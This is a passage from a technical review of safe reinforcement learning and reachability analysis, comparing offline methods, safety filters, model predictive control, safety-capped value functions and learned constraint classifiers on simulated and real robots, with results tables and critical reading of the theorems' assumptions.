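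One way to keep a real margin is to shift g before discounting. Akametalu and colleagues shift it so that it is never negative, and undo the shift afterwards. Safe states then keep negative values, but states that lead to failure only in the distant future can have negative values too.

In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhang (2026) avoid shrinking values with MoViL, a method that trains a sequence of classifiers on recorded steps. The first classifier identifies states from which the agent can stay safe for one step, and each later one adds a step by using the labels from the one before. Every label is 0 or 1, regardless of how many steps the classifier covers.

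They tested it on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must steer around a round obstacle. MoViL misclassified 0.6 per cent of the safe states and 0.4 per cent of the unsafe ones. A network trained with a sign-preserving discount and known dynamics did about as well, misclassifying 0.9 and 0.2 per cent. So a threshold at zero can work, at least when failures come quickly. Given the task's geometry, a car that can no longer avoid the obstacle hits it within about ten steps, when γᵏ is still close to 1. The test therefore provides little evidence about failures hundreds of steps away.

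### From a budget to an action

Once the search has found the budget z*(x), the agent needs an action that is good for that budget and similar to the recorded ones. A policy network that outputs an average action can fail badly. For example, if half the recorded boats pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average course leads into the obstacle.

EpiFlow uses flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into realistic actions. Each training step pairs a recorded action u with a noise sample e and picks a random point on the line between them, (1 − s)e + su. The network learns the velocity u − e at that point. To generate an action, the computer starts from new noise and follows the learned velocities from s = 0 to s = 1. With enough noise samples, the generated actions steer some boats left and others right, in the same proportions as in the recordings.

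The network also has to favor better actions. The first version of EpiFlow gave each recorded action a weight that grew exponentially as the action's Q value at z*(x) fell. Tayal and Tayal prove that, with perfect training, the policy's probability of choosing an action is proportional to the action's probability in the recorded data times this weight.

The current version builds on Flow Q-learning, which Chae (2026) summarises in *Flow Actor-Critic* as two losses. The first trains a flow model to imitate the recordings, as above. The second trains another network to produce an action from noise in a single step. This loss favours actions with better Q values, but adds a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the network's action and the one the flow model generates from the same noise. The penalty keeps the network close to actions for which the recordings provide evidence.

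### Boats, walking robots and cars

The boat task has two round obstacles of radius 0.4, a goal position and the same current as the earlier boat examples. Tayal and Tayal recorded a million steps by simulating 2,500 boats that took random actions for 400 steps each. The other tasks use public recordings from DSRL, a collection of datasets for safe offline learning. In five of them, a simulated robot must move forward without exceeding a speed limit. In the other three, a car must press buttons, reach a goal or push an object while avoiding hazards. These eight datasets contain between 249,000 and 2.87 million steps each.

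The main competing method is FISOR, which also learns from recorded data. According to *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), it learns an estimate of the safety value S. It then chooses good actions within the limits set by that estimate, using a diffusion model, which, like a flow policy, generates actions from noise. To separate the effect of w from that of the policy network, Tayal and Tayal also combined FISOR's safety value with EpiFlow's flow policy.

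The table gives the normalised reward, where higher is better, followed by the normalised cost, which here measures safety violations. All figures are averages over 500 test episodes and five training seeds.

| Task | EpiFlow | FISOR value, flow policy | FISOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 0.82, 0.00 | 0.74, 0.13 | 0.73, 0.86 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.93, 0.00 | 0.84, 0.00 | 0.77, 0.00 |
| Ant | 0.81, 0.00 | 0.72, 0.00 | 0.65, 0.00 |
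| Hopper | 0.15, 0.05 | 0.06, 0.14 | 0.02, 0.16 |
| Walker2D | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.09, 0.25 |
| Swimmer | −0.04, 0.00 | −0.06, 0.06 | −0.07, 0.10 |
| Car, buttons | −0.14, 0.07 | −0.23, 0.33 | −0.27, 0.44 |
| Car, goal | 0.02, 0.01 | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.02 |
| Car, pushing | 0.22, 0.06 | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.10, 0.24 |

EpiFlow was at least as good as both alternatives on every task. Replacing its value function with FISOR's lowered the reward on seven of the nine tasks and raised violations on seven, so the improvement does not come from the flow policy alone.

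Its absolute performance was much less even. The reward was high for the boat, HalfCheetah and Ant, but only 0.15 for Hopper and 0.10 for Walker2D, and below the benchmark's zero point on two tasks. Violations still occurred on five tasks. The benchmark counts a normalised cost below 1 as safe, but a state constraint allows no violations. In their own tests on DSRL data, Wang and Zhang set the limit at 10 units of cost per episode. On that scale, Walker2D's normalised cost of 0.10 would be one unit per episode.

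The safety signal may explain part of the difficulty. For the boat, g varies with the distance to the nearest obstacle. For the DSRL tasks, Tayal and Tayal set g to −10 when the recorded safety cost is 0 and to 10 otherwise, so a robot just below the speed limit gets the same g as one standing still. This jump in g also removes one of the main advantages of w, its continuity, because w is continuous only if g is. With this signal, w can be 0 at a safe state and about 9 at a neighbouring state that will fail in ten steps, so the network again has to fit a jump. For the speed tasks, speed minus the limit would be a natural continuous alternative if the recordings include the speed.

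### Comparisons with other offline methods

Another test used four tasks in which a simulated ant, ball, car or drone runs along a corridor. The baselines included C2IQL, which limits the total safety cost, and V-OCBF (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2026). V-OCBF learns a model of the dynamics and a barrier function, which marks the edge of a safe region, and uses both to correct unsafe actions.

| Method | Ant | Ball | Car | Drone |
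|---|---|---|---|---|
| EpiFlow | 0.33, 0.00 | 0.33, 0.00 | 0.95, 0.00 | 0.43, 0.00 |
| V-OCBF | 0.15, 0.00 | 0.20, 0.00 | 0.66, 0.00 | 0.17, 0.00 |
| FISOR | 0.16, 0.00 | 0.22, 0.00 | 0.72, 0.00 | 0.18, 0.05 |
| C2IQL | 0.67, 0.11 | 0.53, 0.11 | 0.85, 0.01 | 0.64, 0.09 |

EpiFlow and V-OCBF both had zero cost to two decimal places, but EpiFlow earned roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times as much reward. C2IQL earned more than EpiFlow on three of the four tasks, with a few violations. C2IQL is safe by the benchmark's standard and would be the better choice on those three tasks, unless the designer needs the strict constraint.

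Two older kinds of baseline did worse. BCQ-Lag, which stays close to recorded actions and adjusts a multiplier on the safety cost, had a cost of 10.32 on the drone task, ten times the limit. CPQ, which penalises unsafe and unfamiliar actions, exceeded the limit on the ball, car and drone tasks and earned almost no reward on the ant task.

Results for the same baseline can vary widely between papers. Wang and Zhang also ran FISOR on these tasks and report a reward of 0.45 and a cost of 0.76 for the ant, while Tayal and Tayal report 0.16 and 0.00. This difference in reward is larger than EpiFlow's lead over FISOR in the table.

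MoViL's scores on the four tasks were 0.61, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.57, with a cost of 0.06 for the ant and 0.00 for the rest. If the two sets of tests are comparable, it did about as well as EpiFlow with the ball and the car and scored higher with the other two. Its policy is much simpler. It imitates the recorded runs that had high reward and low cost, and a safety classifier checks each action. If an action fails the check, the agent instead picks, from ten candidates, the one with the lowest predicted safety cost. MoViL has no budget, which suggests that, on these tasks, filtering good recordings can be as effective as optimising cost and safety together. It depends on the recordings already containing good runs, and random data like the boat's might not contain any.

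### Which parts matter

Most of the ablations used the boat. Raising τ from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of safe runs from 88.9 to 100 per cent and lowered the total reward by only about 2 per cent:

| τ | Safe runs | Violations per episode | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.9% | 1.95 | −485.9 |
| 0.7 | 98.9% | 0.09 | −492.4 |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 0.04 | −496.0 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 0.00 | −496.1 |

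Tayal and Tayal describe the average at τ = 0.5 as too conservative, because it reflects everything the recorded boats did in a given state. Yet the resulting policy was the least safe and earned the most reward. A pessimistic value function evidently doesn't have to produce a cautious policy. If nearly every state has a bad value, the agent may have little basis for telling safe actions from unsafe ones.

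The policy network also made a large difference. With the same value function, the flow policy scored −496 and a diffusion policy −585, both without violations. A simpler network that imitated recorded actions, weighted by their quality, scored −717 and had 18.6 violations per episode.

On HalfCheetah, Tayal and Tayal varied the weight of the penalty for straying from the imitated actions. Reward hardly changed, but the safety cost rose from 0.00 to 0.04 or 0.05 when the weight was 1 or more. A likely reason is that a policy tied too closely to the recordings also copies their unsafe actions.

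Another test added random noise to the chosen actions, with a standard deviation of 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the largest possible action. Safety costs rose only slightly on the boat, HalfCheetah and Ant tasks, while rewards fell noticeably at the highest noise level.

### Chance and verification

EpiFlow assumes deterministic dynamics. If the same action sometimes leads to safety and sometimes to a crash, Q averages the outcomes, so a few good ones can hide a bad one. Recordings of continuous systems also seldom contain exactly the same state and action twice, so the network may learn a single lucky outcome as the normal result. An expectile close to the minimum gives such outcomes more weight, which is partly why Tayal and Tayal chose τ = 0.9 instead of a higher value.

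The EpiFlow paper also describes its safety results as empirical and leaves formal verification to future work. The size of the tests limits what the results can show. If 500 random runs of one policy contain no violation, a designer can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.6 per cent. The check that Tayal, Singh and colleagues applied to their physics-informed networks used 300,000 runs, but it needs a simulator, and offline learning is most useful where there isn't one. *Safe Flow Q-Learning* (Tayal, Tayal and Prakash, 2026) partly addresses this problem by using conformal prediction to adjust a learned safety value for errors caused by limited data.

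## Safe actions first, or safety and reward in one value

Two other methods handle the constraint without a budget variable. The first computes the safety value S, uses it to find the safe actions in each state, and then minimises cost over those actions alone. The second trains a single value that combines the agent's reward with a cap that depends on how safe its policy is.

### Restricting the actions instead of the states

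Wang, Dhande and Bansal (2024), in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance with a Control-Constrained Formulation*, call an action safe if it keeps the system in the region where S ≤ 0 for at least a short time. They then replace the constraint on states with a requirement that the agent choose a safe action at every moment. Their printed definition takes the limit of S as this short time shrinks to zero. Because S is continuous, that limit is its present value whatever the agent does, so the definition would count every action on the boundary as safe. The proofs need a short but positive time.

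For the braking car moving forward, every action is safe inside the viability kernel, and only full braking is safe on its edge.

Their first theorem is that the restricted problem has the same lowest cost as the original one. If a path never enters the forbidden set, then the rest of the path from any point on it is a safe continuation, so S ≤ 0 at that point and every action along the path is safe. Conversely, a path made of safe actions stays where S ≤ 0, and since g never exceeds S, it never enters the forbidden set. Both problems therefore allow the same schedules. The argument requires the exact S and the complete set of safe actions. Li and colleagues use the same set in online reinforcement learning, where the agent maximises reward inside the kernel and tries to recover outside it.

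The second theorem gives the equation:

∂V/∂t + min over safe u of [ ℓ(x, u) + ∇V · f(x, u) ] = 0, with V(T, x) = φ(x)

This is the ordinary HJB equation with fewer actions. The paper also assumes that the dynamics are linear in the action and the running cost is convex in it, so that the best safe action is easy to find.

The theorem's one demanding assumption is lower hemicontinuity, which means that if an action is safe in some state, every nearby state must have a safe action close to that action. The gate violates this assumption. With two moves left, a boat at y = −1 can safely move a full unit right to 0, but a boat at −1.01 can't, because it would end up at −0.01, where it is doomed. The full-unit move stops being safe exactly where ϑ jumps from 1 to 2. The assumption therefore plays much the same role as the inward-pointing condition, and the theorem does not cover problems whose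 value jumps inside the kernel. It also does not show that V is the only solution.

To satisfy the assumption, Wang, Dhande and Bansal let S rise at a small rate of up to η on the edge of the kernel and outside it. This works if S is smooth, but it also lets the system leave the kernel. In practice they set η to zero, so the theorem does not cover the controller they run. They acknowledge that it is hard to find a set of actions that is safe, complete and lower hemicontinuous.

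Their formula also forbids actions that reduce S on the edge, a problem that is easier to fix. Taken literally, the formula would let a boat touching a river bank slide along it but never steer away, and the lowest cost would be wrong. Requiring only that S does not rise gives the right set of actions.

Outside the kernel, the same formula holds S constant to limit the damage, which is a poor recovery rule when the agent can survive a violation. In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) point out that even minimising the worst future violation may never return the agent to safety. A robot that is 1 unit over its speed limit has a worst violation of at least 1 whatever it does, so it gains nothing by slowing down. They instead minimise the discounted sum of violations, and prove that in deterministic problems, with a discount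 factor close enough to 1, the agent then returns to safety whenever some policy can bring it back.

### Two small grids instead of one large one

Without a budget axis, the computer solves two problems on the original grid. Wang, Dhande and Bansal tested this on Altarovici and colleagues' boat problem, again with 70 grid points per axis, but with a two-second time limit and a cost that adds up the distance to a goal over time. They ran each method from 100 random starts.

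| Method | Safe runs | Average extra cost | Computation beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe actions first | 100% | – | 21 minutes |
| Epigraph method | 96% | 4.5% | 390 minutes |
| Sampling-based planner with penalty | 19% | 15.0% | none |
| Same planner with safety filter | 100% | 23.2% | 3 seconds |
| Model predictive control | 11% | 2.1% | none |

The paper's percentages imply that the cost comparison covers only safe runs, so the 2.1 per cent in the last row is based on 11 runs.

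In theory the first two methods find the same answer, and the gap between their results seems to come from the budget grid. From one starting state, the epigraph method had a cost of 3.62 with 70 budget points and 3.52 with 210, compared with 3.51 for the method without a budget. Both methods need a grid over the state variables.

### How an error in S spreads

The cost-minimising agent has an incentive to go up to the edge of what S permits. Suppose a network has learned p + 0.45v² − 1 for the braking car instead of p + 0.5v² − 1. At v = 1, the apparent edge is at p = 0.55 instead of 0.5, and the car accelerates freely until it gets there. Staying on that edge would take a braking rate of 1.11, but the car can brake at no more than 1, so no action passes the test. Even under full braking, the car stops 0.05 beyond the wall.

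Errors in S also make V wrong at earlier moves. If S is too low by 0.01 one move before the gate, the position −0.01 looks safe. A boat at −1.01 with two moves left then heads there, at a predicted cost of 1, and hits the rocks. The correct plan was to pass on the other side at a cost of 2. If S is slightly too high, a narrow passage can look unsafe, which forces a long detour.

Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, note that learned safety values can err in either direction, so some states where failure is unavoidable are classified as safe. They train the network to make the safe region as large as possible while satisfying an inequality that pushes the remaining error towards caution. Lin and Bansal's *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) instead corrects the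 function after training. It simulates the learned safety policy from many starting states, finds the failing start with the highest predicted safety, and shifts the whole function enough to classify that state as unsafe. One badly misjudged state can therefore shrink the safe region everywhere. The check also concerns the policy that always puts safety first, whereas a cost-minimising agent spends much of its time near the edge of the safe region.

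### Safety filters

A safety filter leaves an agent's action unchanged if it is safe and replaces it otherwise. The filter uses the same S and the same safe actions, but the underlying policy may have been trained without regard to safety. In that case, its plans can work badly when the filter restricts the agent's actions.

For example, a boat at −0.9 has two moves left to pass the gate at 0. It can cover that distance in its last move, so a policy that ignores the rocks may wait. Waiting at −0.9 is unsafe, and a filter that substitutes the nearest safe action moves the boat to −1. From there the boat can safely move only to −2, at a cost of 2. Minimising cost over safe actions from the start would have sent the boat right at once, for a cost of 1.

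In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues show that the fault lies in the training. They keep the filter on while the agent learns, as if it were part of the environment. Waiting then leads to a cost of 2, so the boat learns to go right. They prove that if a policy is within ε of the best in the filtered environment, then running it with the same filter is safe and gives a result within ε of the best safe policy. This is close to a discrete-time counterpart of the theorem by Wang, Dhande and Bansal, because the filter allows every safe action and blocks all others.

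The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which requires the exact kernel, and every episode must start inside that kernel. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, Oh and colleagues saw no violations during training, and the filtered agents' final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered agents.

### Using S at the end of a short plan

Model predictive control carries out the first part of each plan and then plans again. In the braking-car test by Yang and colleagues, a controller of this kind crashed when its horizon was too short. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, April 2026) added the requirement that each plan end in the kernel.

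With an exact S, any horizon is then long enough. If the present plan ends in the kernel, some action keeps the system there. Adding that action to the rest of the plan gives a valid plan for the next step, so a valid plan always exists, a property called recursive feasibility. The planner must also be able to find such a plan, which is a separate difficulty.

The method was tested on a simulated robot arm with 14 state variables. With weakened motors, the arm had to move a heavy load past a cylinder. A network supplied the learned S, which the filter also uses. One planning step is 0.04 seconds. The table gives the share of 100 runs that had no collision.

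| Planning horizon | S at the end of the plan | No S | No S in the plan, then a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 80% | 53% | 80% |
| 8 steps | 81% | 70% | 83% |
| 10 steps | 84% | 81% | 88% |
| 12 steps | 84% | 83% | 90% |
| 15 steps | 88% | 84% | 82% |

Adding S helped most when the horizon was short. But the filter was at least as safe as the new method at every horizon except the longest. The new method brought the arm slightly closer to its goal at horizons of 6 to 12 steps, though this comparison leaves out runs with collisions.

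Of the new method's 83 failures, 72 began when the planner could not satisfy the S constraint, although the arm was still inside the learned safe region. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the optimisation, since a learned S can vary rapidly. An error in S could also be the cause, as it was for the car at p = 0.55, where no action was good enough. A stricter threshold on S would normally guard against such errors, but the researchers found that it can make the planning problem harder and the solver less stable.

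On a real robot arm with a virtual obstacle, the new method was safe in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 4 for the filter and 3 for the planner without S. With only ten trials per method, a lead this large over the filter would turn up about 8 per cent of the time even if the two were equally safe.

### One value with a safety cap

All of these methods need S before they can optimise anything else. Rao and colleagues learn S and optimise reward together. They maximise non-negative rewards r, and their g is positive on safe states, so the signs are the reverse of those above. This report uses their signs from here on.

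In each state x, the agent chooses an action u and an opponent then chooses a disturbance d. A safety value Y measures how safe the agent's current policy is after that first step:

Y(x, u, d) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), E[ Y(x′, u′, d′) ] }

This is Fisac's discounted recursion, with u′ and d′ taken from the current policies of the agent and the opponent. The joint value Q uses Y as a cap:

Q(x, u, d) = (1 − γ) min{ r, g(x) } + γ min{ r + E[ V(x′) ], Y(x, u, d) }

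V(x) = max over u of min over d of Q(x, u, d)

When the reward terms are smaller than Y, the right-hand side of the second equation reduces to r + γ E[V(x′)], as in the ordinary Bellman equation. When Y is smaller, the value of the future is limited to its safety value. An action that leads to failure should have a negative Y, which makes its Q negative, while safe actions keep a Q of at least zero. An agent that picks the action with the highest Q therefore avoids the unsafe action, however large its reward.

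The update for Y is a contraction with factor γ when the policy is fixed, and so is the update for Q when Y is fixed. But the policy depends on Q, and Y depends on the policy. Suppose two actions have joint values of 5.00 and 5.01 and lead to safety values of 1 and −1, respectively. A change of 0.02 in Q can switch the policy from one action to the other and change Y by 2. Rao and colleagues therefore cannot show that the combined update is a contraction.

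Instead, they let Y learn faster than Q, with the ratio of Q's step size to Y's going to zero. Y can then converge to the safety value of the current policy before the policy changes much. When actions tie, Y may keep moving between the values of several policies, so the proof tracks a set of possible values instead of a single one.

### What the proof covers

The convergence results apply to finite tables. If Q is already close to a table that ranks safe actions above unsafe ones, it moves towards such tables exponentially fast. If g is also scaled up enough, Q converges to the best return any safe policy can achieve.

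The convergence theorem assumes that Q settles into values near a safe table, and the proof does not show that training from an arbitrary start will reach such values. The theorem also does not guarantee that the agent is safe while it learns, as Rao and colleagues note.

There is no such guarantee for neural networks. In the experiments, the learning rate for Q stayed at half the rate for Y, so the ratio did not go to zero. Rao and colleagues chose this setting because training was stable and took a reasonable time.

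### How to scale safety against reward

The cap compares a safety margin, perhaps in metres, with a sum of rewards, so the result depends on their units. Rao and colleagues multiply g by a factor K.

Suppose a robot can stand forever in one of two places, with γ = 0.99. In the first, the reward is 1 per step and g is 1. In the second, the reward is 0.5 per step and g is 2. Both are safe, and the returns are 100 and 50. With K = 20, the caps are 20 and 40, and the joint values are 19.8 and 39.6. The robot therefore chooses the second place and gives up half the return it could have had for extra margin it didn't need. With K = 101 or more, neither cap has any effect, and the robot chooses the first place.

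In general, the theorem requires

K ≥ (2 − γ) R / ((1 − γ) δ)

where R is the largest reward in one step and δ is the smallest unscaled safety value of the safe policies, over all states in the kernel. For γ = 0.99 and R = 1 this is 101/δ. A finite table can have a positive δ, but in a continuous problem δ is zero if the kernel contains a state with g = 0, such as a car standing at the wall. No finite K then satisfies the condition. Rao and colleagues also bound the loss for a finite K by comparing the agent with policies that keep some positive margin from every state in the kernel. That bound doesn't help with the car at the wall, because no policy can have a positive margin there.

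The test of K's role used a car much like the braking car. The car must keep its position between −1 and 1, but its reward is highest at a target of 1.2. A table with about 60,000 states gave exact values. The optimality gap is the return a policy loses compared with the best safe policy.

| Method | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Optimise over safe actions only | 0 | 0 |
| Rank safe actions by a safety-blind value | 0.30 | 0.51 |
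| Safety filter on a safety-blind policy | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Joint value, K = 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint value, K = 10,000 | 0.54 | 3.04 |
| Joint value, K = 5,000 | 1.11 | 3.56 |
| Joint value, K = 1,000 | 5.61 | 11.20 |

Every method was safe. The first row, which Rao and colleagues use as the reference, is in effect the approach of Wang, Dhande and Bansal, and it needs no K. The joint value matched it only at the largest K, and at half that K it did worse than the filter. A large K is expected here because allowed positions on this grid come within 0.01 of the limit. This makes δ 0.01, and with γ = 0.99 the theorem would require K to be at least 10,100. A finer grid would require an even larger K.

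### When an average hides a failure

The recursion for Y averages over random next states. Suppose an action leads to a state with safety value 1 with probability 0.6 and to a state with value −1 with probability 0.4. The average is 0.2, so the action looks safe although 40 per cent of runs fail. With g = 1 now and γ = 0.99, Y is 0.208. Multiplying g by K also multiplies Y by K, so Y stays positive.

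Yet under the safety theorem, the agent stays in the kernel with probability 1, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee is possible because Rao and colleagues call an action safe only if it leads back to the kernel with probability 1 under every disturbance. They then assume that for every other action, some disturbance makes Y clearly negative. The action in the example is unsafe by their definition but has a positive Y, so unless another disturbance makes Y clearly negative, the assumption fails and the theorem does not apply. They say they need this assumption because they know nothing about the values of Y outside the kernel.

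The assumption can also fail without randomness, because Fisac's discount can give a positive Y to an action that leads to failure only in the distant future.

One remedy is to weight failure more heavily than safety. If failure had a value of −99 and safety 1, the average would be negative whenever the probability of failure exceeded 1 per cent. The designer would need to know how small the relevant probabilities can be. Changing K would not help, because K scales both values equally.

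A worst-case rule avoids the problem by taking the lowest value among the possible next states, which is −1 in the example. Rao and colleagues' recursion does this for disturbances that the opponent controls, so a designer who can bound the randomness can treat it as one of those disturbances. Oh and colleagues likewise require every possible next state to lie in the kernel, and average only the rewards. The worst-case rule is cautious, and if the randomness has no bound there may be no safe action. In their survey, Ganai and colleagues say that safety values learned with a Bellman recursion are rigorous only for deterministic dynamics or random dynamics with known bounds.

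Ganai, Gong and colleagues accept some risk and estimate the probability of ever violating the constraint:

P(x) = 1 if x is forbidden, and otherwise the average of P(x′)

Averaging is correct here because the average of 0-or-1 outcomes is a probability. If the two next states in the example mean certain safety and certain failure, P is 0.4. But P doesn't account for near misses, and the constant 1 also satisfies its recursion.

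### Results with neural networks

Rao and colleagues trained networks on 11 simulated tasks, most of them with robots that had to move forward without falling or exceeding a speed limit. A second network acted as the opponent by pushing the robot's torso. The pushes had a maximum strength, above which every method had many violations. The results below are averages over 1,500 test episodes, 300 for each of five training runs. In each pair of numbers, the first is the reward and the second is the number of time steps per episode with a violation.

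| Task | Joint value | Safety filter | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267, 0.03 | 1,170, 0.00 | 1,074, 0.97 |
| Walker2D | 2,870, 0.00 | 973, 0.00 | 3,963, 0.25 |
| Ant, speed limit (v1) | 941, 0.00 | 633, 0.00 | 63, 1.03 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit (v1) | 2,238, 0.00 | 1,152, 0.00 | 2,296, 0.36 |
| Walker2D, speed limit (v1) | 2,057, 0.02 | 576, 0.21 | 1,178, 1.52 |

The joint method got more reward than the filter on 10 of the 11 tasks and was within 0.1 per cent of it on the other, balancing a pole. It had some violations on four tasks. On Hopper, where a fall ends the episode, its violation rate of 0.03 means about 45 falls in 1,500 episodes. The filter also had violations on four tasks, and its highest rates were on the two Walker2D tasks with a speed limit. The opponent was a trained network, so it may not have found the most damaging pushes.

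For each task, K was set to the largest value that caused neither violations nor unstable training, which ranged from 200 to 1,200. In a separate test on four tasks, raising K from 200 to 2,000 generally increased the reward with little effect on safety, but training on Walker2D became unstable at high values. The settings chosen for each task are far from what the theorem requires. On the pole-balancing task, where the reward is about 1 per step and K was 200, the theorem would require δ to be at least 0.5.

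The filter in this comparison corrected a policy trained without it. By the theorem of Oh and colleagues, a policy trained with an accurate filter in place should lose much less reward, but Rao and colleagues did not test such a policy. Their results therefore show that the joint value has a large advantage over adding safety after training, but they do not show how it compares with learning S first and then optimising over safe actions.

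## When the forbidden set must itself be learned

All the methods so far start from a known constraint function g, such as the distance past a wall. Nobody can write such a formula for a spilled drink, a damaged parcel or an abusive sentence, but people recognise these failures when they see them. A designer can therefore collect examples, label each one as safe or failed, and train a classifier on the labels. The classifier's output, ĝ, then takes the place of g. (Costs are minimised again here, and g is again positive on forbidden states.)

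### How an error in g carries over

Suppose that ĝ is within ε of g at every state. Along any path, the largest value of ĝ is then within ε of the largest value of g. Take the schedule of actions that is best under g, whose worst value is S(x). Under ĝ the same schedule scores at most S(x) + ε, and the best schedule under ĝ scores no more than that, so Ŝ(x) ≤ S(x) + ε. Swapping g and ĝ gives the opposite inequality, and therefore

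|Ŝ(x) − S(x)| ≤ ε

By the comparison principle of Altarovici and colleagues, the auxiliary function w obeys the same bound:

|ŵ(t, x, z) − w(t, x, z)| ≤ ε

A designer who knows ε can stay safe by accepting only states with Ŝ ≤ −ε. This does not work with the sign-preserving discount, which leaves safe states no margin below zero on an endless task.

Only underestimates of g are dangerous, since overestimates just make the agent more cautious. Because any function that is positive exactly on the forbidden states can serve as g, the margin depends on the forbidden state that the classifier most confidently labels safe. If ĝ runs from −1 to 1 and equals −0.9 for one unusual kind of spill, the margin has to be at least 0.9, which rules out nearly every state.

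The bound also assumes that the agent knows the dynamics. If a learned model's one-step prediction is off by 0.001, and the dynamics stretch distances by 10 per cent per step, the predicted state can be off by 0.1 after 25 steps and by more than 1 after 50.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Training lowers the average error on recorded examples but does not control the error at every state, so the agent can choose to go to states where the error is large.

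Suppose a reef has 1,000 passages, half of them blocked, and a classifier labels 99 per cent of them correctly. It labels five blocked passages as open and five open ones as blocked. If the blocked passages are shorter than the open ones, an agent steering a boat at minimum cost takes the shortest passage labelled open, which is blocked, and hits the rocks every time. Leaving out the cost does not remove the problem, because an agent that minimises Ŝ also prefers actions whose estimates are too low.

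Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study the same effect for learned rewards in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees a good policy in the worst case. But a reward model can have low error on its data and still lead to a policy far from the best one, mainly because optimising the policy changes which states it visits. Their theorems are about rewards, though the reef example shows that constraints have the same weakness.

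### A robot with an open bag of sweets

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a robot arm not to spill Skittles from an open bag. Its controller receives only camera images and the arm's position. A world model, a network trained on recordings, compresses these inputs into a long list of numbers called the latent state and predicts how each action will change it.

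The recordings consisted of 1,000 runs with random actions, 150 in which a person picked up the bag without spilling, and 150 with spills. The lead author marked by hand the frame where each failure began, which took about two and a half hours. A classifier trained on these labels supplies ĝ. The researchers then learned S with Fisac's discounted recursion, using only runs predicted by the world model, so this step required no more spills on the real robot.

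They first tested the approach on a simulated car that must avoid a round obstacle, a problem for which a grid gives the exact answer. The value learned from images wrongly classified 0.3 per cent of all states as safe and 2.1 per cent as unsafe. A network that received the car's true position and the true g did about as well, wrongly classifying 1.1 per cent as safe and 0.8 per cent as unsafe. Of 250 starting states from which the car could stay safe, the image-based policy kept it safe from 240 and the other policy from 246.

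In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking either over. The arm could touch and tilt them, so a rule against collisions would not have worked. In one recorded failure, the classifier flagged the state as unsafe only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, while the learned value already marked it as unsafe at step 14. The table gives results over 50 runs. The baseline, SQRL, estimates the discounted risk of a violation and rejects actions whose risk is above a limit.

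| Method | Safe success | Violation | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy with a penalty | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Filter using the learned S | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The stricter SQRL filter had only one more violation than the new one, but it almost never let the arm finish its task. A fifth of the runs with the new filter still ended in a violation.

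On the real robot, Nakamura and colleagues trained a deliberately bad policy from demonstrations with a sealed bag. It spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and in three of those four only a single sweet fell out. The filter intervened whenever the predicted value was above −0.3 instead of 0. This margin protects against small prediction errors, but not against errors that make an unsafe state appear clearly safe. The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills with two kinds of M&Ms, whose bags are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the image encoder represented the bags similarly, although the world model had never learned how the stiffer ones move.

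This work learns the safety value but does not solve the full problem. A separate policy does the task, and when the filter intervenes, the filter takes the safest action without considering the cost. The paper also states that the method has no formal guarantee, because it is not known how errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function combine.

### Failures that the state does not contain

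A value function can predict failure only from the information in its state. For instance, the arm's cameras can't see where the sweets are inside the bag. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this with a robot holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax had to stay at or below 72°C, but an ordinary camera shows temperature poorly. With only that camera, the filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it lifted the pan every time.

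The ordinary camera's images removed only about 22 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, while the infrared images removed 80 per cent. The usual accuracy score partly hid this difference, because a simple classifier on the latent state was right 87 per cent of the time with the ordinary camera and 97 per cent with infrared.

In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera shows a spill clearly once it has happened, but not whether one is coming. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model had put the chance of a spill below 20 per cent. Kim and colleagues therefore used 50 recorded spills to set a stricter threshold. Full bottles then spilled in 14 per cent of runs, close to the 12 per cent target. But the stricter threshold also meant that the robot completed the pouring motion in only 18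 per cent of runs with an empty bottle, compared with 60 per cent when it also had a touch sensor.

Extra sensors can help even if the robot has them only during training. When the researchers trained the wax model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The filter still could not distinguish temperatures well, so it lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures.

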